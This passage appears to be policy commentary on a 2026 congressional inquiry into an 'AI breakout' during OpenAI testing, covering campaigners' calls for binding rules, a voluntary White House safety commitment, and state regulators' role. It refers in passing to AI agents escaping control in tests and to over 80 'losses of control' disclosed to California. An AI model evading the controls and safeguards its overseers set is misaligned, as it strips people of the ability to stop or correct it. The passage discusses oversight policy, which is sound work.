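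### Campaigners who want more

Some of the people who most wanted an investigation welcomed this one but wanted more. The headline of Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) also included the words "Only a Start". The consumer group Public Citizen and about forty other organisations had called for a congressional investigation on 31 July, nearly six weeks before Hawley opened his.

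They also wanted binding rules. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), the groups argued that OpenAI had designed the test, set the agents' goals and controlled the safeguards, while the public and other companies bore the risk. They dismissed the industry's new alliance on AI security, saying such alliances cannot force anyone to join, set uniform standards or hold a company to account when it fails.

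The White House tried the voluntary approach again two months later. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, it announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". A promise of audits is better than none, but nobody can enforce a moral obligation in court, and Hugging Face would not have learned from the commitment whom to call in July.

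The campaigners are right that an inquiry changes little by itself, and OpenAI could legally ignore the request that began this one. But they may be underrating it, because binding rules written without knowing why the tests restarted could easily target the wrong thing. If the tests restarted because no one had to approve them, Congress should require a named person to sign off. If someone approved the restart after reading a full account of the June alarm, another signature would not have helped, but a rule letting an outsider stop the test might have.

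Public Citizen and its allies also asked Congress to preserve the states' power to regulate AI, a request that deserves more attention than either side has given it. California got OpenAI to reveal more than 80 losses of control during testing, and a federal law that took such cases away from the states would remove the investigators who have found out the most so far.
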